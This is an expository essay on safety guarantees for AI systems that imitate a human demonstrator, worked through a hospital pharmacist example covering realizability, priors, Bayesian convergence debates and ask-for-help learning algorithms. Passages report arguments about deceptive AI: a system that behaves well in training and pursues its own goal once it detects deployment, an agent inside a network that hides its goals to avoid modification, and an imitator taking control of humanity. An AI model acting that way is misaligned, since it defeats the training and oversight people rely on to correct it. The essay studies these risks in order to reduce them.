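A pharmacist who fits one of the models in January may fit none of them by June. Cohen and colleagues' setting allows for some changes, because a model can depend on the whole history of orders and decisions. A model could describe a pharmacist who becomes stricter after a patient has been harmed, for example, or less reliable in the tenth hour of a shift.

Suppose the pharmacist approves a high dose until a national safety alert, and never afterwards. If the class contains only models with fixed habits, the one that always rejects the dose will have dropped out before the alert, and the imitator will go on approving. But suppose the class also contains a model that starts rejecting the dose at the alert, and the alert appears in the record. Before the alert, this model keeps its weight relative to its counterpart that always approves, so afterwards the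 imitator can't approve the dose on its own.

This protection has a price in prior weight. With equal weights, allowing for ten possible changes in every combination divides w by 1,024.

Changes that the record doesn't show are harder to deal with. A colleague may explain a new danger over lunch, or a manager may press for faster approvals because beds are short. The pharmacist may be ill, or may move to a children's ward, where the models have to extrapolate. A model can assign a probability to an unseen change, such as 10% that the pharmacist has already become stricter. But that model still gives approval a positive probability after the actual pharmacist has decided never to approve the dose again. The hospital's claim about the pharmacist can then be false even though the theorem holds for the model.

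If the pharmacist accidentally clicks "approve" on daily methotrexate even once, or a stand-in approves it under the same login, any model that gives this approval probability zero permanently loses all its weight. Strictly speaking, a pharmacist who occasionally clicks the wrong button is not someone who would "never" approve the order. The hospital therefore needs to confirm dangerous approvals before recording them and give each person a separate login.

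Goel and colleagues also cover a person who changes between training and use, but their guarantee then requires one policy that matches the earlier person in the earlier setting and the later person in the later one. Such a policy can exist if the pharmacist moves to a new ward and meets different orders. It can't exist if the pharmacist starts to decide the same orders differently, because every policy in their class is deterministic and gives only one answer to the same order at the same step.

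### When the machine changes the person

The imitator may itself cause the change. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that AI values analytical traits. They studied settings where candidates are being selected, such as hiring, so their findings are only indirect evidence about a professional answering queries.

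If the pharmacist is more careful when answering queries than in ordinary work, the imitator learns the more careful habits, and the hospital loses little. The danger is that the pharmacist relaxes, assuming the software has already caught the worst orders. The imitator then learns from a less careful pharmacist than the hospital had before, and α/w limits only the approvals that this less careful pharmacist would never make.

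*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a case study in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated diagnosis task kept making its errors after the AI was gone, even though the errors were easy to notice. A hospital can reduce this risk by hiding the imitator's tentative answer when the imitator queries the pharmacist, but the pharmacist may still see the imitator's past approvals in patients' charts.

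High agreement between a person and a machine can also be misleading. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compared how often auditors of mental health services gave a pass before and after an AI began making recommendations. Pass rates hardly changed for auditors who agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time, but some rose or fell sharply for those who agreed more often. This is only an association, but it means an assessor can't treat agreement with the imitator as proof that the pharmacist hasn't changed.

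Cohen and colleagues' fairness condition rules out some of these effects, because it forbids reactions to who made the earlier decisions. It allows a pharmacist to become stricter after a dangerous approval, but a pharmacist who becomes stricter only if the software made that approval violates it. The condition also fails if doctors write orders more carelessly after decisions they know came from the software.

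The bound of α/w on single approvals doesn't require fairness, because a model can take the record of queries into account. Theorem 5 does require it, because it compares the imitator's work with what would have happened if the demonstrator had made every decision. Suppose that after two years of answering only occasional queries, the pharmacist has forgotten the danger of daily methotrexate and would now approve it. An approval by the imitator would then violate a claim about the pharmacist as they would have been had they stayed in practice, but no longer a claim about the pharmacist as they are now. The hospital probably meant the first claim, but the safety case has to specify which one it makes.

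### Whether checking the class is circular

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can check realizability without solving the safety problem again. To apply Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm, someone must verify that the model class contains a theory that is correct in every detail relevant to harm. In an open-ended domain, the draft argues, this amounts to verifying that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the bound was supposed to establish. The draft is unsigned, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with language models, so the argument has to be judged on its merits alone.

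A co-author of the paper by Bengio and colleagues had already accepted part of this in a forum post introducing the paper, agreeing that obtaining the Bayesian posterior and the estimates of harm is probably the hard part. The co-author describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. On that view, realizability is a premise that other evidence must support.

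The circularity objection is too strong in the hospital example, because realizability requires only that one of the 1,000 models is correct, and nobody needs to know which. If an assessor could verify that model 417 describes the pharmacist, the imitator would have nothing to learn. In a narrow task, a designer might be able to show from the structure of the class that it contains a correct model. If pharmacists followed fixed written rules and differed only in ten yes-or-no habits, a class with all 1,024 combinations would include every pharmacist.

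Real pharmacists don't behave so neatly, and the theorem requires the right probability for every decision, including the harmless ones. So the objection is strong in practice, even though checking the class isn't circular in principle. The draft also criticizes the bound for lacking "graceful degradation" when the class is wrong. Goel and colleagues prove a guarantee that does degrade gradually, but only for their own algorithm, and it is too demanding for the hospital. Another remedy, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem, is to find bounds that need only a partial theory. For the hospital, that might be a correct model of which orders the pharmacist would never approve, even if it couldn't predict every borderline dose.

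### Testing the fit

An assessor can begin by testing the models on held-out decisions, which are recorded decisions the designer didn't use to build or train them. In the example with two models, 5,000 held-out decisions would include about 500 borderline doses. Model A predicts 300 approvals for these, and the pharmacist would have made about 350, a difference of more than four standard deviations. The test would correctly reject A, but because of a harmless error. If the designer then changed A's probability for borderline doses to 0.7, A would probably pass, because 5,000 records are unlikely to include an order for daily methotrexate.

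Even with perfect agreement on 5,000 held-out decisions, the model could still be wrong on up to about 1 in 1,700 orders, at 95% confidence. The held-out decisions should also come from the ordinary stream of orders, because decisions made in answer to queries overrepresent the cases on which the models disagree.

A posterior predictive check can reveal patterns that all the models miss. The assessor uses the posterior to simulate many sets of decisions on the same orders, then compares them with the pharmacist's actual decisions. For example, the simulations might reject about 12% of orders at every hour, while the pharmacist rejects 12% by day but only 6% after three in the morning. This would suggest that fatigue or night-time pressure is missing from the class. But the check covers only the patterns the assessor chooses to compare, and it can't test decisions on orders that never came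 up.

For rare dangers, the hospital can plant invented orders among the real ones and block them from reaching patients. Even if the pharmacist rejects all 300 planted orders for daily methotrexate, the approval rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The pharmacist may also recognise the planted orders and take more care with them. Bengio similarly objects that safety tests of AI systems are spot checks under conditions that may differ from actual use.

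The hospital can also give the planted orders to the software and compute the lowest probability of approval that any model in the top set gives each order. This takes none of the pharmacist's time, and a result of zero proves that the imitator can't approve that order on its own with its current top set. In the example, daily methotrexate would pass on the first day, because B is still in the top set, and fail about 4,000 orders later, so the hospital has to repeat the test whenever a model drops out. The test would still miss the order for trimethoprim if nobody had thought to include a patient who takes methotrexate at home.

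## Whether a designer's belief can stand in for knowledge of the person

Even after hundreds of planted orders, the hospital won't know which model describes its pharmacist, or whether any of them does. A vendor can argue that probabilities are meant for this kind of uncertainty, and that the hospital should use the mean risk over the prior instead of demanding a bound for one person. If the vendor is right, the hospital doesn't need to divide by w.

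### The case for using the mean

Suppose the prior includes everything anyone knows about the pharmacist. For someone with those beliefs, each model d is correct with probability w(d), and if it is correct, the probability of a lethal approval is R(d). The overall probability of a lethal approval is the sum of w(d) × R(d), which is the mean risk. R(this pharmacist) probably differs from the mean, but nobody can base a decision on it because its value is unknown. An insurer with the same beliefs would use the mean to price a policy for the hospital.

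Requiring a bound for each person can make a lethal approval more likely. Suppose the hospital can choose between two imitators. The first is harmless with 999 of the models and has a 1 in 20 risk with the last, so its mean risk is 1 in 20,000. The second has a risk of 1 in 11,000 with every model. Only the second meets the target of 1 in 10,000 for every possible pharmacist. But if the hospital believes the prior, choosing the second nearly doubles the probability of a lethal approval.

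The vendor can also point out that R(d) is itself an average over quiet and bad shifts, the random stream of orders and the algorithm's random draws. Someone who knew all of these in advance would put the risk at either 0 or 1. If the hospital is willing to average over its ignorance about shifts, the vendor can ask why it won't do the same with its ignorance about the person.

The hospital can check how often bad shifts and difficult orders occur, but it has only one pharmacist, so its records can't show whether the right weight for a model was 0.001 or 0.01. This difference doesn't refute the vendor, because a decision-maker who really holds the prior still has no better figure than the mean.

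The argument is weak where it assumes that the prior includes everything anyone knows. A designer who gives 1,000 models equal weight usually does so for convenience. Colleagues who have worked with the pharmacist for ten years know much more, and a mean calculated with their knowledge could be far higher or lower.

The weights also add up to one, so they leave no probability for a pharmacist whom none of the models describes. If the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance of such a pharmacist, and nothing limits the imitator's risk in that case, the mean risk could be 1% or more, at least 100 times the target. To meet the target by averaging, the hospital would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the class contains a correct model, or have separate evidence that the imitator is safe when the class doesn't contain one.

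### Training on samples from the prior

In an online discussion with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, Kosoy defended a related proposal to train a system on environments drawn at random from the prior. Hubinger was worried about deception, in which a system behaves well during training and then pursues its own goal afterwards. Hubinger also expected deceptive systems to be simpler than honest ones, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to behave well in training. A deceptive system can therefore have a very simple goal, while an honest one must contain the designers' full objective.

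Kosoy replied that a deceptive system could not tell when training had ended. Kosoy argued that, under realizability, we can pretend that the true environment is also drawn from the prior, so deployment looks like one more training example.

Kosoy added that realizability, in this Bayesian sense, means that the bounds depend on the true environment's prior probability. A prior-averaged guarantee is therefore weaker by a factor of 1/w when applied to the real person, where w is the prior weight of the model that matches them. If one of 1,000 equally weighted models matches the real pharmacist, a million simulated pharmacists would include about 1,000 who behave exactly like the real one. A system that misbehaved only with this kind of pharmacist would probably do so during training, where the designer could catch it. But if the matching model had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, training would almost certainly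 never include it, and the system could detect from the real pharmacist's habits that training was over.

Hubinger thought it was probably impossible to stop a competitive system from telling training and deployment apart. After Kosoy explained the definition, Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability but seriously questioned whether that assumption could apply in practice. The hospital has reason to share this doubt, because real orders contain misspellings, local abbreviations and references to other records. If the simulated orders lacked any of these, a system could use them to recognise real orders. Kosoy's argument requires a prior that covers everything the system observes, which is much more than the pharmacist's decisions.

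### Readers who don't share the prior

A safety case also has to convince people who didn't choose the prior. Suppose a regulator has studied many pharmacists and believes that 5% of them match the dangerous model, which has a 1 in 20 risk. The designer gives that model a weight of 0.001 and calculates a mean risk of 1 in 20,000. The regulator calculates 1 in 400, which is 25 times the limit. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. The pharmacist and the patients may have different beliefs again.

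The effect of such a disagreement is easy to bound. If a reader gives no model more than k times the weight the designer gives it, the reader's mean risk is at most k times the designer's. For the regulator, k is 50. Someone who knew which model was correct would give it all the weight, so k would be 1/w and the bound would be e/w, as before. Dividing by w therefore covers every disagreement about the weights within the class. A reader who largely agrees with the designer needs a much smaller factor, and a designer can calculate the risk under many priors at once.

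A designer can also lower the mean without making anyone safer. Suppose they add 9,000 harmless models to the class, share the weight equally again, and leave the imitator's risk with each original model unchanged. The mean falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000, but w also falls by a factor of ten, so e/w is still 1 in 20. An assessor who looks only at the mean would count this as an improvement.

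The mean also doesn't show who bears the risk. Liu and Li found that Thompson sampling can do worst when the true model has little prior weight. If an imitator behaves the same way, most of the risk will fall on the patients of unusual pharmacists, perhaps one who trained in another country or has spent a career treating poisonings. Low risk at other hospitals doesn't protect these patients. Staff often know when a colleague's habits are unusual, which weakens any claim by the vendor that nobody knows in advance which hospital will be unlucky.

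### From a group to one pharmacist

A vendor could make the prior less subjective by basing it on records. Suppose that, according to the records, the dangerous model matches 1 in 1,000 hospital pharmacists, 1 in 50 of those who trained before hospitals had software alerts, and 1 in 10,000 of those who specialise in rheumatology, where methotrexate is a routine drug. The hospital's pharmacist belongs to all three groups, and nobody has measured the rate among rheumatology specialists who trained before the alerts. The mean risk is 1 in 20,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200,000, depending on which group the vendor uses.

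Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower group fits the pharmacist more closely but has fewer members, so it provides less data. The narrowest group contains only this pharmacist, and the only data about it are the pharmacist's own decisions. A designer who sets the weights from records has to choose a group, and the safety case should state which one and why.

Lawyers have a similar dispute about whether group statistics can prove a fact about an individual. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver sued a bus company after an unidentified bus forced her into a parked car. The company had the only bus franchise on that street, but Massachusetts's highest court held that this wasn't enough to show that the bus belonged to the company. Many lawyers agree that a court needs evidence about the particular case. Critics reply that we trust eyewitnesses only because people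 in their position are usually right, so the value of their testimony also depends on a group rate.

One proposed way to separate the two kinds of evidence is to ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the facts had been different. A witness who saw another company's bus would probably have described a different bus, but the franchise would have been the same whoever owned the bus. By this standard, the answers the hospital's pharmacist gives to queries are evidence about her or him, since a different person might have answered differently. A mean over the prior is not, because the theorem would give the same figure for any pharmacist.

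The comparison with courts is limited because courts assign blame for past events, while doctors and insurers routinely use group rates to make decisions about the future. The hospital can use them too, as long as its safety case presents 1 in 20,000 as the risk with a pharmacist drawn from a named group, not as the risk with its own pharmacist.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

A vendor might also say that the choice of prior matters less and less, because the data will eventually correct it. Doob's theorem and related results seem to support this. They imply that someone who updates a prior in the usual way must be certain, before seeing any data, that their probability for any hypothesis about the data will tend to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this certainty is a defect, because Bayesians must be certain that they will succeed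 even at tasks where failure is typical.

Belot's argument concerns questions that no finite amount of data can settle. Suppose a system watches a pharmacist decide the same kind of borderline order forever and tries to predict whether the pharmacist will eventually stop approving such orders for good. However long the record, the pharmacist could still approve another order or reject all the rest. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after any finite record, some continuation would put the probability of "yes" at one half or more and another would put it below one half.

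Someone who controlled the record could keep an open-minded system from ever settling on an answer. They would extend the record until the system rated "yes" at least as likely as "no", then extend it until the system rated "no" more likely, and repeat this endlessly. Belot proves that sequences with this effect are typical in a topological sense. To illustrate, suppose two players take turns adding a block of decisions to the record. Whatever the first player adds, the second can ensure that the system never settles. Yet the system's prior gives probability zero to the set of all such sequences.

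Adjusting the prior doesn't solve the problem. If the designer moves some weight to sequences on which the system fails, the new prior fails on infinitely many others and still gives them probability zero. Belot objects that Bayesians are "forbidden to think that there is any chance" of being fooled in the long run, though he grants that every method of answering such a question fails on some sequences. The same objection applies to Freedman's examples of convergence to a wrong answer, because the prior gives those failures probability zero too.

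Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, quotes an older defence of Bayesians by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who thought it inappropriate for them to ask why they should believe that the real situation is outside a set of probability zero, because "the measure in question is your degree of belief." Bayesians who hold the prior already believe that it is. This defence is reasonable, but it gives a regulator with a different prior no reason to be confident. As Zaffora Blando acknowledges, the theorem provides no external guarantee that the beliefs will converge to the truth.

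Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that topology and probability are separate theories, so a topologically large set needn't have positive probability. Huttegger also objects that no real learner sees an endless record. Under a prior that gives every finite record some probability, the system could go on to succeed or fail after any such record, so we can't tell the two apart by observation. If we treat events as the same when they differ only by a set of probability zero, the theory no longer includes the failures.

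Huttegger's focus on finite records suits the hospital, which has a million orders. But convergence means little for a question about a finite record. After all million orders have gone through, the hospital can find out whether any approval was lethal, but it is then too late to prevent one. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) later argued that standard probability theory can't adequately represent hypotheses that no finite investigation can reach, and proposed a nonstandard framework.

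Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, avoids Belot's conclusion by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their individual probabilities. The convergence theorem depends on this rule, so without it Bayesians may give a positive probability to their own failure to converge.

*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, by Nielsen and Stewart, develops this reply. It argues that many critics have misread Belot, who says only that modesty should be permitted, not required. It compares the dispute to Bruno de Finetti's argument about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Countable additivity rules out a fair lottery of this kind, because equal ticket probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one, yet it seems reasonable to believe that such a lottery could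 be fair.

Nielsen and Stewart also prove that every ordinary prior has a modest counterpart, which agrees with it on every event that a finite record can settle but gives probability 1 to every topologically typical set. Two designers could therefore make the same predictions about all million orders and still disagree completely about whether their systems would succeed in the limit. An assessor can't tell which designer is right by comparing those predictions with the hospital's records.

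Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, doubt that such priors are modest. They show that someone who holds one can become certain of a false hypothesis, and that the prior can give this outcome a positive probability. That person could not tell this apart from becoming certain of a truth, and would make the same decisions in either case. Similarly, a designer's admission that the system may be wrong helps the hospital only if it changes what the system does, for example by making it query more often.

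Zaffora Blando identifies problems to which Belot's objection doesn't apply. If the prior gives some probability to every finite record, beliefs converge to the truth on every sequence for questions that a finite amount of data can settle and for quantities that longer records approximate ever more closely. But every sufficiently complex class of questions includes some for which failure to converge to the truth is topologically typical.

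None of this affects the hospital if its pharmacist is in a countable class. Belot's failures have a combined prior probability of zero, so they also have probability zero under any model to which the prior gives positive weight, as do the exceptions to Doob's theorem. Belot likewise notes that a prior is consistent at any hypothesis to which it gives positive probability.

The hospital's remaining doubts are whether the pharmacist is in the class and how the imitator behaves before it has learned enough. Belot's argument is no reason to reject a safety case that uses 1,000 models.

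### A thousand hospitals

A mean can support a claim about total harm when the people are drawn from the population that the prior describes. Suppose a vendor supplies 1,000 hospitals, each with one pharmacist drawn at random from a profession in which 1 in 1,000 matches the dangerous model. On average, one hospital has such a pharmacist and faces a 1 in 20 risk of a lethal approval, so the expected number of hospitals with a lethal approval is 0.05. If a regulator sets a limit of 0.1 for the whole group, the vendor meets it without knowing which hospital is at risk.

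The vendor must use data to estimate how common each model is among pharmacists. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 pharmacists matches the dangerous model, it would need to examine about 3,000 pharmacists chosen at random and find no match. If the dangerous model differs from the safe ones only on rare orders, the vendor can't identify a match from ordinary records and would also have to test the pharmacists on invented orders.

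The hospitals that buy the system may not be a random sample either. Short-staffed hospitals have the most reason to buy it, and overworked pharmacists may have riskier habits. If the dangerous model is five times as common among pharmacists at the buying hospitals, the expected number of hospitals with a lethal approval rises to 0.25, which is over the limit.

Even when the total is acceptable, the mean is the right figure for a single hospital only until someone learns more about its pharmacist. If records show that the pharmacist almost certainly matches the dangerous model, the vendor's own prior, updated on those records, implies a risk of nearly 1 in 20 at that hospital. The same decision theory that justified using the mean requires this update. A vendor that avoids a cheap test because it might reveal such a match can't defend that choice by citing the original average.

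### Actions that no human would take

The prior weights don't matter if the imitator's risk is the same with every model. The clearest case is an action that every model gives probability zero. Suppose an intruder gets into the hospital's computers and orders a lethal injection for every patient on a ward. If all 1,000 models give approval zero probability, the imitator can't approve the orders on its own, whether it averages its models or takes the minimum. This is true for any w, and even if the pharmacist isn't in the class, as long as they would also reject the orders when queried.

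Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they write, and very few would accept human extinction if they gained it. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would be imitating any human very poorly. They expect an advanced imitator to imitate well, so they think it would probably not do this. They conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from systems that plan over the long term, such as many reinforcement learners.

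In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument was weak. He argued that people may never have taken total control because they were unable to, which doesn't show that they would refuse if they could. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that people usually gain power gradually and that very few would want extinction. Barnett was also fairly confident that very few would want it, but saw this as an extrapolation to conditions nobody has experienced. He expected imitators to be safe mainly because they wouldn't be very powerful.

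The hospital faces a smaller version of this problem. No pharmacist has ever been able to approve 10,000 orders in a minute, so the records can't show what the pharmacist would do with that ability, and the models' predictions about it are guesses.

Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people want humanity to become extinct, so an imitator of those people could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's phrase "very few humans" allows for such people, which makes this part of their argument a claim about an average. If one person in a million would accept extinction, the average over humanity is reassuring, but it doesn't make an imitator of that person safe. Similarly, the hospital might employ a pharmacist who wants to harm patients, so the claim that no pharmacist would approve the injections has to hold for every pharmacist it might employ.

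The class may also contain models that don't describe humans at all. Cohen and Hutter discuss David Krueger's suggestion that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve this goal as a human would". An imitator might then learn to pursue the goal by any means. They reply that the difference would show up in human data, because even very careful people don't plan optimally. A model that behaved like a human in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would be complicated, so a predictor that favours simple models would give it little weight.

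Cohen and Hutter also address an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that a trained neural network might contain an agent with its own goals, and that this agent would behave well during training to avoid being changed. They point out that the argument was about reinforcement learning, and give two reasons to doubt that it applies to imitation. First, such an agent would need to believe in a world that continues after the current calculation, and predicting a human doesn't require that belief. Second, the agent's only useful function during training would be to pass on the output of the part of the network that imitates the human. A fixed instruction could do this equally well, so further training should tend to replace the agent. Cohen and Hutter don't consider the second reason conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

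These arguments suggest that dangerous non-human models would have little weight, but even a weight of 1 in 1,000 is too much for an imitator that averages its models. If the class consists of 1,000 readable sets of rules, the designer can check that each one would reject the injections.

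## Requiring deferral that is safe for every person in the class

The imitator can be safe for every pharmacist in the class if it defers often enough when the models disagree about an order. With this guarantee, the hospital would not need to argue about whose prior is right. The main reason to require it is that nobody can undo a lethal approval.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. A typical algorithm tries every action, and researchers judge it by its average loss per step. By that standard, an imitator that makes one lethal approval in a million hospital orders does extremely well. The hospital would still switch it off the same day, because the other decisions can't make up for the patient's death. Plaut and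 colleagues therefore require the total chance of a catastrophe over the whole period to be small.

A similar argument applies to averages over people. If the hospital's pharmacist matches the one dangerous model out of 1,000, the imitator's good behaviour with 999 people who don't work there does not offset the danger.

Irreversible errors make a bad prior harder to correct. A designer who chose the wrong weights can adjust them after seeing some early errors if those errors are recoverable, but if they are lethal, the first sign that the weights were wrong may be a death. A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on the weights, so a mistake in them can't make it false. Irreversibility alone still doesn't refute the case for using the mean, since a death is permanent whichever imitator causes it.

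### Acting only when every model agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the best-known standard of this kind, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. At each step, a learner receives a case and either answers or abstains. If it abstains, it observes the correct answer, possibly with random noise. If it answers, it must be accurate to within a set tolerance, and one inaccurate answer makes the run a failure. The probability of a failed run and the number of abstentions must each stay below a chosen limit. Both limits must hold for every target in the class and every sequence of cases, even if an adversary picks them. The hospital's claim has the same form, since a single lethal approval in a million orders violates it.

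The simplest KWIK rule requires a finite class and a consistent demonstrator. Suppose the pharmacist always decides the same order in the same way, and each of the 1,000 models predicts either approval or rejection with certainty. The imitator keeps a list of the models that have not yet been wrong. If they all agree about an order, it acts. Otherwise, it queries the pharmacist and deletes every model that predicted wrongly.

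For example, suppose 600 models remain when a doctor orders methotrexate for daily use, and 20 of them predict approval. The imitator queries the pharmacist, who rejects the order, and this permanently rules out the 20 models.

The correct model never leaves the list, so any unanimous answer matches the pharmacist's. R(d) is therefore zero for every d in the class. Each query deletes at least one of the 999 wrong models, so there are at most 999 queries, or about 0.1% of the orders. The designer doesn't need to choose a prior or a threshold.

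Cohen and colleagues' imitator follows the same rule if its models are deterministic and start with equal weights, and alpha is below 0.001. A wrong prediction reduces a model's weight to zero, and all the others stay in the top set. The imitator acts if those models agree and always queries if they don't. Its risk is then zero, and the limit on its queries falls from 5 × 10²⁵ to 999, so the larger limit comes from allowing for people who act inconsistently.

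The number of queries depends on the number of models, and the number of possible situations can be far larger. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present, unless another particular regular is there to stop it. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who the two are. With 30 regulars, there are over a billion possible groups but only 870 possible pairs, so the rule needs at most 869 queries.

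As with the order for trimethoprim, the rule fails when all the models are wrong in the same way, because their agreement prevents a query. Li and colleagues assume realizability for their accuracy requirement and leave learning without it as an open problem.

Permitting no errors raises the limit on how many queries a learner may need. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports an earlier result that if a learner may make k mistakes, the limit for N models falls from N − 1 to (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)). For 1,000 models, permitting one mistake reduces it from 999 to about 63. The learner queries only when the smaller side of a disagreement has more than about 32 models, which can happen about 32 times. Otherwise it follows the larger side. If the larger side is wrong, at most 32 models are left, and the learner can finish with the no-error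 rule.

The hospital can't use this relaxed version, because the one mistake it permits could be a lethal approval. It also requires the learner to find out when it has made a mistake. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that work on this version assumes feedback at every step, whether or not the learner abstains, but the hospital's imitator finds out what the pharmacist would have decided only when it queries.

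### Inconsistent people and infinite classes

The rule stops working if the pharmacist approves a borderline dose only 70% of the time. Suppose the imitator deletes every model that gave the pharmacist's decision a probability below 0.5. The correct model gives approval a probability of 0.7, so the imitator deletes it after the first rejection. The correct model has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten such queries. If the imitator instead deletes only models that gave the decision zero probability, it keeps the correct model but also most of the wrong ones.

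When answers are random, KWIK requires the learner to estimate the probability of each one. For a single kind of order, Li and colleagues' limit on queries is ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the tolerance and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 50,000 queries. With the same settings, choosing among 1,000 models takes on the order of 160 million queries, ignoring constants.

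An estimate within 0.01 of zero still can't establish "never", because it is compatible with approving one lethal order in a hundred. With a tolerance of one in a million, the limit rises to about 5 trillion queries. Even a test designed for very rare events would need about 9 million refusals in a row. The top-set imitator doesn't have to estimate the rate, because a single model that gives approval zero probability can block the order. But it does have to decide when to drop a model, and that decision again depends on alpha and the prior weight.

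The N − 1 limit on queries gives no bound when the class is infinite. Suppose the pharmacist approves a drug up to some highest dose, which could be any amount between 0 and 100 milligrams. The unanimity rule approves doses up to the largest one the pharmacist has approved, rejects doses at or above the smallest one the pharmacist has rejected, and queries anything in between. The queries never end if every new order falls in that gap, but if the doses are spread evenly at random and the cut-off is in the middle, the imitator makes only about 27 queries in a million orders on average. Some infinite classes need few abstentions even when an adversary picks the cases. For example, Li and colleagues show that three are enough to learn the distance to an unknown point on a flat surface.

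A finite class can also be impractically large. Suppose an order has 20 yes-or-no features, and the pharmacist rejects exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations because it is lethal. Each approval rules out only one combination. If a million orders all had different combinations, the imitator would have to query every one until the lethal combination appeared.

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" because a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples when there are n features. A learner allowed to guess could approve everything and make only one mistake, but in this example that mistake kills someone. If the pharmacist instead approved exactly one combination, the learner could reject everything, and its only mistake would be to refuse a drug that someone needed. Whether the demand for certainty is excessive therefore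 depends on which error the learner is avoiding.

### A rule based on similar cases

Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure similarity instead of searching for certainty. Each input is a list of n numbers, such as the dose, the patient's age and their kidney function. At each step, the system either acts or queries a demonstrator, whom they call the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs from every step gives the probability of avoiding a catastrophe altogether. The system never observes these payoffs, because people see only whether a catastrophe has happened.

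Regret is the logarithm of the demonstrator's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the system's. A regret of 0.01 means the system's chance is about 1% lower. For a pharmacist who would never make a lethal approval, a small regret is therefore roughly the risk that the imitator adds. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps with a query to tend to zero as the number of steps T grows, for every demonstrator who meets the assumptions. No prior appears in the bound.

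The central assumption, local generalization, is that if the system copies what the demonstrator did in a similar case, the chance of a catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two cases, where L is a constant. If L is 1 and two orders are 0.001 apart, copying the answer adds a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor who safely ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. It is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

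Local generalization alone isn't enough. Theorem 4.1 shows that if the share of steps with a query tends to zero, the worst-case regret grows without limit. An earlier version of the paper measured regret as the difference between the system's and the demonstrator's probabilities of catastrophe. By that measure, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the demonstrator would certainly have avoided.

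The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of the two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a query in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million orders, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, so the system has to guess on about 900,000 orders and gets about half of them wrong. With L equal to 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 400,000, so 450,000 wrong guesses create about a two in three chance of a catastrophe. With a trillion orders, 100 million queries and 10 billion sections, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about four in a million.

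This happens because the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of safe actions. Theorem 5.2 gives a positive result for simpler classes. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions. For 1,000 deterministic models, it is at most nine, because ten inputs have 1,024 possible patterns. Another measure is the Littlestone dimension, the number of errors that an adversary choosing the inputs can force the best possible learner to make. It is also at most nine for the 1,000 models.

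The theorem applies if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also applies if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated, meaning that no group of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as common as it would be if inputs were spread evenly. The hospital's orders would make this limit on concentration hard to meet, because doctors repeatedly prescribe a few standard doses.

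### How the algorithm works

The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and gives them all the same weight. On each order, it does the following:

- With a fixed probability p, it queries the demonstrator and reduces the weight of every policy that was wrong.
- Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes the action that policy recommends.
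- It looks for an earlier, similar case where it queried the demonstrator and the demonstrator took that action. If there is one within a set distance, it takes the action. If not, it queries.

The random queries limit how often the algorithm differs from the demonstrator, and the distance check limits the danger each time it does. For a finite class of N policies that includes the demonstrator's, the expected number of differences is at most 2 ln N / p².

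For 1,000 models, a million orders and inputs described by one number, the paper's settings give p = 0.1 and a maximum distance of 0.0001. The limit on differences is about 1,400, and each difference adds a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, so the total added risk is at most about 0.14 × L. The limit grows with the logarithm of the class size, so a million models would only double it.

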